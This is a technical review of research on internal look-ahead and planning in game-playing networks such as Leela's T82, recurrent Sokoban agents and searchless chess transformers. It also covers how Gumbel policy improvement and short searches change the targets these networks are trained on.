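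The search succeeds because it evaluates the position after the winning move. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, T82's value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average. After the winning move, the average rises to 75.6%, which is enough to outweigh the move's low prior. The policy network scores moves in a single pass, without this second evaluation. Its internal look-ahead contributes to the winning move's score, but not enough to rank it first.

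The next table compares the rebuilt targets with the policy at T82's output and at its penultimate layer. Lower cross-entropy means a closer match.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Target's average share for the winning move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability at the penultimate layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability at the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy at the penultimate layer (nats) | 1.72 | 1.03 |
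| Cross-entropy at the output (nats) | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Puzzles where the penultimate layer is closer to the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

In the forgotten puzzles, then, the last layer usually moves the policy away from the target that training would have used. This is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, since a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the output ranks the wrong move first. But the selection does not explain the 93.1%, because the search could also have preferred T82's safer move, and it rarely did.

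If these positions had appeared in training, they would have produced a strong correction. The target gives the winning move a probability of 93.1% on average and T82 gives it 16.9%, so the push on the move's score would be about +0.76, out of a possible +1.

Sandmann and colleagues think the positions most likely never occurred in training, though they did not check the training data. The puzzles come from Lichess games, where players often allow combinations that a strong searching program would have avoided. The absence of these exact positions would matter little if T82 had trained on many similar ones, but how often it did is unknown.

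The table also shows why training would keep a final layer that makes such mistakes. The layer raises cross-entropy by about 0.51 nats in forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.50 in solved ones. Because there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, the average over both sets falls by about 0.23 nats per puzzle. The layer also improves play in full games by 600 Elo. To correct the mistakes without losing these gains, gradient descent would have to produce a final layer that recognises the exceptions, which requires enough examples of them.

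T82's training produced look-ahead that still works in many of the forgotten puzzles, but it did not teach the network to always act on the result when it conflicts with a preference for safe play. Training on the search targets would have penalised this failure, but only in positions that the training included.

The simplest explanation is that the training data contained too few suitable examples, but the final layer might also lack the capacity to tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones. Adding the rebuilt targets to T82's training data would help distinguish these explanations. If the override faded and the network played ordinary games as well as before, missing examples would be the more likely cause. However, puzzle training weakened BT4's ordinary play, which suggests that the added targets might weaken T82's too.

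Leela's full engine corrects most of the mistakes if it searches enough positions. It found the first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, and in 97.8% when limited to 800. When Sandmann and colleagues took the priors from the penultimate layer instead of the final one, the engine found the first move in 75.3% of them with 8 positions. In solved puzzles, the final layer gave better priors, but the difference nearly disappeared after 32 positions.

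### Chess or the search target?

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they examined, which differ in width, depth and training. But they ran their steering and look-ahead tests only on T82, and Jenner and colleagues and Cruz also used only that network. The comparison with random weights shows that T82 acquired its look-ahead in training, but that training involved more than imitating the search's visit distribution. T82 also had to predict the result of the game and how long it would last, and information about future moves could help with either task.

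Chess itself may also explain the look-ahead. Representing the next few plies would help a network predict the moves of strong human players, because those players chose their moves with later ones in mind. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They also suggest that DeepMind's searchless chess transformer, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations and resembles T82 in design and strength, may look ahead too. To isolate the effect of search-made targets, researchers would have to train networks with the same architecture on the same positions, change only the targets, and run the look-ahead tests on each network.

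## Does internal look-ahead depend on the kind of training target?

A network can learn to look ahead without training on search output. Agents trained only on reward in the puzzle game Sokoban form plans that reach dozens of moves ahead, and researchers changed the agents' behavior by editing those plans. In chess, the best evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela's T82 network. Because T82 was trained on search results, we can't tell from it whether another kind of target would have produced the same ability.

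### Learning from reward alone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the game ends. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on levels with four boxes. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

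This training never gives the network a set of move probabilities to match. The network plays a move $a$, and training compares the reward that follows, $g$, with the network's own forecast, $v$. The push on the logit of each possible move $b$ is

$$(g - v)\,(\mathbb{1}[b = a] - p_b)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[b = a]$ is 1 for the move played and 0 for the others.

In the earlier position, the network gives moves X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only Z wins. If the forecast is 0.2, playing Z raises Z's logit by 0.64, but the network plays Z only one time in five. Averaged over the network's choices, the logits change by −0.10 for X, −0.06 for Y and +0.16 for Z. The search-improved target changed them by −0.28, −0.17 and +0.45, whether or not the network played Z.

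Both methods raise the probability of the same move and strengthen whatever in the network helps to identify it. If working out later moves helps, training on reward can teach the network to do this, though reward is a noisier signal.

### Why extra steps help a recurrent network

The strongest of these networks is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It keeps a separate memory for every square of the grid, and each layer updates a square's memory using that square and its neighbours. In the main version, three layers run in sequence, and the network repeats the sequence three times before each move, making nine layers of calculation in total. The memory then carries over to the next move.

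A DRC can continue a calculation from one step to the next, whereas a network like AlphaZero's starts from scratch at every position. If the DRC's memory already holds part of a route for a box, running the same layers again can add the next few squares. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

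After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while a large ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory, solved 96%. But repeating the same layers is not essential. A version with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly on medium levels but eventually solved 94% of them, while the version that repeats three layers solved 91.5%.

### Reading and editing the plan

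Strong play and good use of extra time suggest planning, but a large set of learned rules might produce both. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans in a DRC's memory. For each square, they trained a small probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes predicted far better from the network's memory than from the picture of the board, so the network, rather than the probes, did most of the computation needed for the predictions. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when plotted over the whole board.

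They then edited the memory in levels that had a short and a long solution. On the squares of the short route, they added the pattern the probe classifies as "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the required direction. The agent normally takes the short route, but after the edits to its own path, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's path worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Patterns from random probes worked at most about a third of the time.

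Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without creating an obvious dead end. Editing the agent's own planned path worked in only 7% of cases, so on hard levels the network's behavior seems to depend mainly on its plan for the boxes.

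The same network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles start in the first five steps of a level. The accuracy of the network's plan rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside them. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before acting, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. Training on reward had apparently taught the network to delay risky pushes while its plan improved, which AlphaZero's policy network cannot do.

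A recurrent network is also an imperfect comparison for T82, because it can build up a plan over many moves instead of within one forward pass. The ResNet is a closer match. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with reward alone and could decode its future box movements about as well as the DRC's. Its plan improved through the early and middle layers of each pass. It did not improve from one move to the next, as expected of a network that recomputes everything at each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. All the intervention results above come from recurrent networks, so there is less evidence that a single pass both forms a plan and acts on it.

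### One plan or several?

The two groups disagree about whether the DRC also searches. Bush and colleagues saw it build several plans at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they compare this to bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first planned a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. They take these revisions as a sign that the network evaluates its plans.

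Taufeeque and colleagues also saw revisions, but they saw no sign that the network holds competing plans at once and picks the one with the higher value. They could not find separate values for separate plans in its memory. Levels that needed more extra steps did not make A*, a standard search algorithm, examine more positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to individual channels of the memory, many of which directly represent how strongly the agent tends to move in a given direction, soon or much later.

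A network that revises a single draft plan could produce the same series of plans as a network that compares two drafts, so observing how the plans change cannot show which of these a network is doing. The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but the evidence for internal search is about as weak as in T82.

### Targets taken from a chess engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the searchless DeepMind chess networks mentioned earlier. They labeled positions from 10 million human Lichess games using Stockfish 16, which searched for 50 milliseconds per position or, for move values, per legal move. These targets also come from search, but they are scores or a single best move instead of a visit distribution.

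They compared three targets using a 9-million-parameter network. An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts the winning chances after that move. A state-value network takes only a position and predicts the winning chances there. A move-imitation network takes a position and predicts Stockfish's best move. The table gives their relative Elo ratings, each with an uncertainty of 20 to 30 points.

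| Target | How the network chooses a move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Scores each legal move | +492 | +252 |
| State value | Scores the position after each legal move | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | Picks the most probable move in one pass | 0 | 0 |

The large advantage of action values came from having about 30 labels per position, and it disappeared when every network had 40 million examples. Imitating the best move still produced by far the weakest player. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is because the label discards everything except the top move, and that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this. In the Hex experiments, matching the whole visit distribution gained about 50 Elo over predicting the chosen move, so the explanation is plausible, but it may not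 account for the whole 250 Elo gap.

Another part of the gap probably comes from how the networks choose moves. Choosing by state value amounts to a one-ply search, as in the Leela team's value test. The action-value network has to work out the effect of a move itself, but it considers only one move per pass. The imitation network has to compare all the moves in a single pass. It would benefit most from internal look-ahead but is the weakest player, so these ratings are little evidence of which target most encourages look-ahead.

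Lengthening the search used to produce the labels made hardly any difference. An action-value network solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on labels from 0.05-second Stockfish searches, and 83.3% when the searches took 0.5 seconds. A network of this size may be unable to learn what the longer search finds, or the shorter search may already find nearly everything these puzzles require. Stockfish itself solved 99.8% of a larger puzzle set with the 0.05-second limit.

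Architecture mattered far more than the training target. With the same data and target, a transformer solved 83.3% of puzzles, while a simple convolutional network that the team did little to tune solved 17.3%. Among transformers of equal size, accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues note that extra layers could give a transformer room for the repeated steps of a search. The gain from 8 to 16 layers fits that idea, but depth also helps with many other calculations.

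In the team's tournament, the largest network was about as strong as T82's raw policy, which reached 2,292 Elo. Strong players who reviewed its games found that when it lost to another program, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder. None of these experiments examined the networks' internals, so the engine-trained networks may look ahead as T82 does, or may reach the same strength by judging positions well.

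### Root probabilities without a tree

A training target can keep the same form while the process that produces it changes. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree in expert iteration with a temporary copy of the policy network. The method is meant for problems with so many possible continuations that a search rarely visits the same position twice, leaving too few visits to each position to average.

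At the current position, the search picks a first move with the PUCT rule, as AlphaZero does. The temporary policy then picks every later move for both players. When the simulation stops, the value network scores the final position, and a small REINFORCE update makes the moves that led to good scores more likely in later simulations. The update changes only the last part of the policy network, so it takes little compute. The program then trains the permanent network on each first move's share of the simulations.

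Plain Monte Carlo search runs the same simulations as Policy Gradient Search but never updates the policy. In the one-player game described earlier, plain Monte Carlo search with an undecided policy would average the −3 and the 2 on the right, and so recommend the reward of 1 on the left. Policy Gradient Search can learn during its simulations to take the 2, and a tree search can do the same by visiting that move more often. The plain search's target assumes that the network will keep playing as it does now, while the targets from the other two searches reflect better later moves.

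Anthony and colleagues compared Policy Gradient Search, plain Monte Carlo search and tree search in Hex, with 800 simulations per move and six networks. On average, Policy Gradient Search was about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo search and about 20 Elo weaker than tree search. These differences grew over repeated rounds of training. The raw networks trained with tree search were the strongest, and those trained with plain Monte Carlo search were the weakest.

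So search can produce useful improved targets without a tree, and the quality of the later moves it considers affects how strong the raw network becomes. The experiment measured only playing strength, so it doesn't show whether better targets also lead to more internal look-ahead. The better experts may equally have taught the network to judge positions better.

### Training on the future moves themselves

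Suppose a network gives the rook check in the earlier sacrifice the right probability but cannot predict which of ten queen moves comes next. In AlphaZero's training, its policy loss for this position is already as low as possible. If the target also included the player's next move, spreading the probability evenly over the ten candidates would add $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, to the loss, and the network could remove that addition only by identifying the mating move.

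*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), from DeepMind, trains a language model to track the board and write out a search tree before it chooses a move. Training can then correct individual branches, including refutations of moves that nobody plays. The paper calls this internal search because the model produces the tree itself, without a separate search program. But the model writes the tree over many forward passes, and each pass can use the output of earlier ones, so the model does not need to look ahead within a single pass.

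*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains a chess network to predict future moves and positions together rather than in order. The network's input is the current position followed by placeholders for the next move and what comes after it, by default to a horizon of 4. The network fills in all the placeholders, revises its predictions over 20 rounds, and then plays the first move in the sequence. A prediction about a later position can change the first move because every part of the sequence can draw on every other part. The network has only 8 layers, but 20 rounds apply 160 layers in sequence, compared with 15 in T82.

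Both methods supply some of the intermediate steps that AlphaZero's training leaves out. In the counter experiments described earlier, networks trained on intermediate steps succeeded, while networks trained only on final answers failed. Training directly on the future may therefore produce look-ahead much more reliably than training on root probabilities does.

However, as with KataGo's extra output, a network could predict future moves without using them. It could choose its move from patterns and then fill in a continuation that fits. Researchers could test for this by replacing a predicted reply with a bad one and checking whether the first move changes, much as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban.

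### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The table sets out what is known for each kind of target.

| Training target | Network and game | Evidence of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | T82, chess | Future moves influence the choice within one pass |
| Reward | DRC, Sokoban | Plans up to 50 steps ahead, which influence actions |
| Reward | ResNet, Sokoban | Plans decoded within one pass |
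| Stockfish's scores or best move | Transformers, chess | Internals not examined |
| Visit shares from a search without a tree | Convolutional network, Hex | Internals not examined |
| A written search tree | Language model, board games | Look-ahead appears in the model's text |
| Future positions | Diffusion model, chess | Look-ahead is part of the output |

Training on reward produced internal look-ahead in Sokoban, so look-ahead does not always require targets made by search. It might still require them in chess. Sokoban has no opponent, so an agent that can predict its own moves can predict the rest of the game. A push also affects only nearby squares, which suits a network that extends a route one square at a time. In chess, a move can affect the other side of the board, and the player has to allow for an opponent's replies.

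Search-made targets are also not sufficient for look-ahead. Soemers and colleagues trained weighted sums of board features on search results, but such sums cannot represent a future position, whatever the target is. To learn to look ahead, a network needs an architecture that can carry out the calculation and a game in which looking ahead improves play. It is still an open question whether search-made targets make a network that meets these conditions more likely to learn look-ahead than other targets do.

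Comparing the existing studies cannot show whether internal look-ahead depends on the kind of training target, because the networks and tests also differ in other ways. T82 is a transformer with about 100 million parameters that learned from fixed data. The Sokoban DRC is a recurrent network with 1.3 million parameters that learned from its own play. The T82 studies looked for particular future moves in selected puzzles, while the Sokoban studies decoded a plan for the whole board.

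### Changing only the target

A matched experiment would train copies of one network on the same positions, for the same number of steps, with different policy targets. One copy would learn to predict a tree search's visit distribution, and another only the most-visited move. A third would learn the moves of strong human players, whose game records don't include the alternatives they considered. A fourth could learn from a search one ply deep, to test whether look-ahead increases with the depth of the search that produced the target. Either all the copies should have the same value head or none should have one, because predicting the result of the game could itself encourage look-ahead.

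Researchers running T82's look-ahead tests on the copies would have to compare copies of equal playing strength as well as copies with equal training. This is because a richer target gives a stronger player, and stronger players may look ahead more regardless of their training target. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that T82 could solve, and applying the same rule to each copy would give the copies different test sets. Using only the puzzles that all the copies solve would avoid this, but it would leave out those where look-ahead gave one copy an advantage.

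If the copy trained on visit distributions relied more on future moves than an equally strong copy trained on human moves, and this held across several random initializations, the training target would be the likely cause. If all the copies looked ahead equally, chess and the architecture would be enough to explain the look-ahead that researchers found in T82.

Much of the material for this comparison already exists. Ruoss and colleagues released their data and code, and their state-value and move-imitation networks share an architecture and take the same kind of input. They could convert Stockfish's action values into probabilities to get a training target that covers every legal move, without running Stockfish again. These probabilities would not exactly match AlphaZero's visit counts, but the comparison would show whether information about alternative moves changes what the network computes.

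A Sokoban version of this experiment would take fewer resources. Guez and colleagues trained the same DRC networks both to imitate an expert and to maximise reward, and found that the larger network generalised better under both methods, but they compared only performance. The probes that later revealed plans in reward-trained networks could be applied to networks trained by imitation with little change, and a tree search could supply the expert's move probabilities.

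## How does Gumbel policy improvement change what the network is taught?

Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2022 variant of AlphaZero, trains the policy network on the Q-values of a few randomly sampled moves instead of on visit counts. The network can then learn from searches of only two simulations, whereas in ordinary AlphaZero, training on searches that short can make the network worse. But a two-simulation search looks only one ply ahead, so whatever the policy network learns about longer combinations has to come through the value network.

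### How a short search can make play worse

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, hold a search to a simple standard. The move $A$ that it recommends should be at least as good, on average, as a move drawn at random from the policy network's own probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[q(A)] \ge \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

The paper's example of a search that fails this test uses the three-move position from earlier, with a prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q-values of (0, 0, 1). The network alone scores 0.2 on average, because it plays the winning move, Z, one time in five. A search with two simulations scores 0 if it tries the two most probable moves, X and Y, and plays the better one. PUCT also spent its first two simulations on X and Y, so a training target based on those simulations would leave out Z.

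AlphaZero's random noise at the root sometimes brings a move like Z into the search, but it guarantees nothing. If the policy network is already perfect, the noise can only make it worse. The problem is most serious when there are far more moves than simulations, as there can be in 19×19 Go, which has 362 possible moves, including the pass.

### Sampling moves without replacement

Gumbel AlphaZero chooses which moves to search by drawing them at random from the prior, without repeats. It adds a random number $g(a)$ to each move's logit and takes the moves with the highest totals. Each $g(a)$ comes from the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the move with the highest total is exactly a random draw from the prior, and the top $n$ moves are $n$ draws without replacement.

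In the three-move position the logits are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Suppose the noise is 0.2, −0.3 and 1.0. The totals are −0.49, −1.50 and −0.61, so a search with two simulations tries X and Z. It then plays the move with the highest value of

$$g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any function that increases with the Q-value. With $\sigma(q) = 2q$, Z's total rises to 1.39 and it overtakes X.

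Without the search, the network would have sampled X for this draw of noise. Adding $\sigma(q)$ can replace X only with a move that has a higher Q-value. The same holds for every draw, so the recommended move is at least as good on average as the network's own. In this position, the method searches Z 49% of the time and plays it 42% of the time, while the network alone would play it 20% of the time.

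The final comparison has to use the same noise as the sampling, because the sampling already favours probable moves and adding the logits again without the noise would count the prior twice. With a weak function such as $\sigma(q) = 0.1q$, the search would then choose X or Y every time, even after trying Z and finding the win.

### Sequential Halving

When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the search has to divide the simulations among the moves. PUCT is designed to send as many as possible to good moves. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this is the wrong goal at the root, where only the move recommended at the end matters, because no position above the root depends on the average result there.

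They use Sequential Halving instead, an existing method for picking the best of several uncertain options. It splits the simulations evenly between rounds. In each round, it gives every remaining move the same number of visits, then drops the half with the lowest totals. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it runs as follows.

| Round | Moves remaining | New visits to each | Total visits to each |
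|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 46 |

Six simulations are left over after rounding. The search gives the last two moves the same number of simulations, even if the policy network initially assigned one of them a much higher probability.

Below the root, the standard version still selects moves with AlphaZero's rule. A "full" version replaces that rule too, and always picks the move whose share of visits is furthest below its probability under an improved policy. This made only a small difference in 9×9 Go.

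### Filling in the values of unsearched moves

The visit distribution is now a poor target because it mostly records which moves the random draw included. The network could instead be trained on the move that the search recommended. Danihelka and colleagues say this would be enough for many applications, but they prefer a target that uses all the Q-values and trains the network's probability for every move.

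The search has no Q-value for a move it did not try, so they fill the gap with the value of the position itself:

$$\text{completedQ}(a) = \begin{cases} q(a) & \text{if the search visited } a \\ v_\pi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad v_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

An unsearched move therefore counts as neither better nor worse than the network's average choice. The training target is

$$\pi' = \text{softmax}(\text{logits} + \sigma(\text{completedQ}))$$

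which multiplies each prior probability by $e^{\sigma(\text{completedQ}(a))}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. It has the same form as the KL-penalised solution with the two distributions in reverse order.

In the three-move position, $v_\pi$ is 0.2. The table shows every pair of moves a two-simulation search could draw, with $\sigma(q) = 2q$ and probabilities listed in the order X, Y, Z.

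| Moves searched | How often | Completed Q-values | Gumbel target | Visit distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 51% | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| X and Z | 33% | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.21, 0.18, 0.61 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Y and Z | 16% | 0.2, 0, 1 | 0.30, 0.12, 0.59 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

The target raises Z's probability even when the search never tried Z. Both X and Y turned out worse than the position's average value, so Z, the only move left, must be better. The visit distributions would be the same in all three rows if Z lost.

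The function in the paper is much steeper than $2q$:

$$\sigma(q) = \left(50 + \max_b N(b)\right) c_{\text{scale}}\; q$$

For board games, $c_{\text{scale}}$ is 1 and the Q-values lie between 0 and 1. After one visit to each of two moves, $\sigma(q)$ is $51q$, so a Q-value lead of 0.1 multiplies a move's odds by about 160. If the example's Q-values are on this scale, a search that includes Z gives Z almost all the probability, and a search of only X and Y gives Z 99.98%, even though Z was never visited.

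That confidence is correct only because $v_\pi$ is exactly 0.2. In practice the program has to use the value network's estimate. If Z also lost, but the network still valued the position at 0.2, the target would put 99.98% on a losing move. Danihelka and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the network's estimate $\hat{v}$ with what the search found:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{1 + N}\left(\hat{v} + N\,\frac{\sum_{a\ \text{visited}} \pi(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_{a\ \text{visited}} \pi(a)}\right)$$

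where $N$ is the number of simulations. After a search of X and Y, this lowers the value filled in for Z from 0.2 to 0.067, and Z's share of the target from 99.98% to 88%. In their 9×9 Go tests, the mixed estimate worked better than the value network's estimate alone.

### When improvement is guaranteed

The new target passes the same test as the recommended move. Let $w(a)$ be $e^{\sigma(\text{completedQ}(a)) - \sigma(v_\pi)}$, the factor by which the target changes a move's weight before rescaling. It is 1 for an unsearched move, above 1 for a searched move better than $v_\pi$, and below 1 for a searched move worse than $v_\pi$. The improvement in expected Q-value is then

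$$\frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,(w(a) - 1)\,(q(a) - v_\pi)}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,w(a)}$$

Either the two brackets in the numerator have the same sign or the first is zero, so no move contributes a negative amount. The proof works for any choice of searched moves, provided their Q-values and $v_\pi$ are correct.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "greedification", which raises the expected value according to the program's own estimates, from policy improvement, which requires the policy to actually do better. Greedification guarantees policy improvement when the estimates are exact. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) likewise makes this guarantee depend on reliable value estimates and correct backups.

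A trained value network meets neither condition exactly. The guarantee therefore removes the error that comes from a search too short to try enough moves, but not the error that comes from the value network's mistakes. Those mistakes matter more than usual with two simulations, because there is no tree of later positions to average them out.

### Results from two simulations to 400

Danihelka and colleagues ran most of their tests on MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. They trained versions on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move, then measured each version's strength with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2.

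On *Ms. Pac-Man*, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version learned with 2. With 18 or fewer, the Gumbel version searched each sampled move once and did not use Sequential Halving, so the sampling and the new target were enough to make short searches useful.

Shorter searches also need much less computation. On 9×9 Go, cutting the number of simulations from 200 to 16 made training steps up to 11.3 times as fast, and cutting it to 4 made them up to 24.3 times as fast, provided that the training chips could keep up.

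The larger tests used 400 simulations. Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero on 19×19 Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero matched AlphaZero in chess. These results are consistent with the aim of designing a method that was better with few simulations and never worse with many.

The steepness of $\sigma$ mattered little in Go as long as the constant was not reduced below 50. It mattered more in *Beam Rider*, an Atari game that hides part of its state from the player. A steep $\sigma$ there made the agent follow noisy Q-values and neglect what the policy network had already learned, and its scores fell.

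The 9×9 experiments also tested the networks with fewer simulations, down to the raw network with no search. The number of simulations used in play mattered. A network trained on short searches still plays better when it searches longer.

### Many short searches or fewer long ones?

In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) independently tested the same trade-off. (Ti-Rong Wu is not the Wu who wrote KataGo.) On 9×9 Go and Othello, they trained AlphaZero and MuZero with 200 simulations per move, and the Gumbel versions of both with 2 and 16. Each program played 600,000 training games and used 400 simulations per move when tested.

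When trained on equal numbers of games, the 200-simulation programs were the strongest in both 9×9 Go and Othello. In Go, Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 simulations improved slowly but ended about level with the 16-simulation version. Gumbel MuZero with 2 simulations was the weakest, perhaps because so little search gave its learned model too little information. In Othello, which usually has fewer legal moves, 2 simulations did as well as 16 or slightly better.

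These comparisons change both the method and the number of simulations at once. MiniZero left out Gumbel versions with 200 simulations because Danihelka and colleagues had already found them equal to the ordinary versions. The gap is therefore probably due to the number of simulations, but the MiniZero experiments alone do not establish this.

The result is different when training time is equal. In Othello, one iteration took about 379 seconds for AlphaZero with 200 simulations and 23 seconds for Gumbel AlphaZero with 2. In the time AlphaZero completed 300 iterations, Gumbel AlphaZero completed 4,860 and reached about the same strength. The version with 16 simulations ended slightly weaker than both.

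The team then tried a schedule that starts with 2 simulations and rises to 200 near the end, using the same total number of simulations as a constant 16. It lagged for most of training but finished ahead in both board games. In Othello, Gumbel AlphaZero's search passed 16 simulations at about training step 51,000, and it gained 276 Elo between steps 50,000 and 60,000. A long search helps less early in training because it relies on the network's evaluations, which are still poor.

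Across 57 Atari games, MuZero with 50 simulations had the best score in 40, counting ties, but the rising schedule beat a constant 18 simulations in only 25. In *Phoenix*, a shooting game, the agent with 50 simulations stayed at the left edge of the screen, outside the boss's line of fire. It survived longer but scored less than the agent with 2 simulations, which kept approaching the boss and learned to beat it. Gumbel MuZero with 50 simulations did no better in *Phoenix* than ordinary MuZero, so the longer search seems to have caused the cautious play.

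### Trusting some Q-values more than others

Oren and colleagues criticise Gumbel AlphaZero for multiplying every Q-value in a position by the same number. With 64 simulations and 16 sampled moves, Sequential Halving gives eight moves one visit each and the two moves left in the last round 15 each. Gumbel AlphaZero multiplies all their Q-values by 65, although a value based on one visit is much less reliable than one based on 15.

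Their alternative reduces the multiplier for uncertain values:

$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(a) - v_\pi}{\beta\,(1 + s_a^2/\tau^2)}\right)$$

Here $s_a^2$ is the estimated variance of the error in a move's advantage over $v_\pi$, and the program assumes that the error in each Q-value shrinks as the move gets more visits. In the board-game experiments, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\tau^2$ is 0.08. If the variance is $1/(n+1)$ for a move with $n$ visits, the multiplier is about 14 for a move with one visit and 56 for a move with 15. The target therefore stays closer to the prior for moves with few visits.

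They also object to completed Q-values, which give every unsearched move the same value and so discard any differences the network might have learned between them. They added a Q head, an output that predicts a separate value for each move. Its predictions were noisier than those of the ordinary value head, as one might expect, since they cover rarely played moves.

On 9×9 Go with 64 simulations, their formula beat standard Gumbel AlphaZero by 107.8 Elo without the Q head and by 277 with it, averaged over five training runs. The standard version became weaker when a Q head was added, which supports the view that its single multiplier handles noisy values badly.

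They then compared several search methods using the same fixed network, in Go and in chess, with 8 to 256 simulations. The new formula with the Q head was the strongest at every simulation count. Without the Q head, it usually matched or beat the standard formula but did worse at 8 and 24 simulations. They had tuned the new formula's constants at 64 simulations on 9×9 Go, the setting of the main test, so part of its advantage may be specific to that setting. PUCT was the weakest method in almost every case, but the network had been trained with Gumbel, and PUCT might have done better with a network trained using PUCT.

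### What a short search leaves to the value network

These experiments measured only playing strength or game scores, so we can only infer how the length of the search affects internal look-ahead. With two simulations, each Q-value is a single output of the value head for the position right after the move, unless the game ends there, so the target contains almost no explicit look-ahead.

Suppose a position has a mate in three, which takes five plies. A search of 400 simulations may find it by following the line to the end, even if the value head misevaluates every position along the way. The policy network is then trained to predict a move that the network's output without search gives no reason to play. A two-simulation search favours the move only if the value head already rates the next position as winning.

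So the value head has to learn about the combination first, which it can do one ply per round, as in Samuel's method with a one-ply search. Training on final results can speed this up, because every position in a won game counts as a win for the winner, but only if someone plays the combination.

The earlier example of a missed combination shows how much the training target depends on the value head. The policy network gives the winning move 6% and a full search gives it 93%, a push of +0.87 on the move's logit. A two-simulation search would include a move with a 6% prior at least 12% of the time. If the search includes the move and the value head scores the resulting position as a win, the paper's steep $\sigma$ raises the target to nearly 100%. Otherwise the target stays near the prior, assuming the sampled moves look about average.

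The average push is then at least +0.11, an eighth of the full search's, using 2 simulations instead of 800. Many such searches could teach the move with fewer total simulations than one long search. But if the value head does not detect the win, the push is close to zero no matter how often the position comes up.

On T82's forgotten puzzles, the value head often seemed to recognise the winning move, since its estimate of the player's chances rose sharply once the move was played. A two-simulation search that sampled the winning move would usually have been enough to correct the policy. T82 gave the move an average probability of 16.9%, and at that probability the search would sample it at least 31% of the time. However, T82 learned from much longer searches, and a value head trained only with short ones might be worse at recognising winning moves.

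Short searches therefore train the policy network most directly to predict how the value head would evaluate the next position. The network could do this by looking one ply ahead to the position after a candidate move, or by recognising the kinds of move that tend to lead to good positions. The Q head makes this prediction an explicit part of training, because the network must give a value for the position after each of many moves. Longer look-ahead could still develop in the layers that the policy network shares with the value head, which is trained to predict the result of the whole game.

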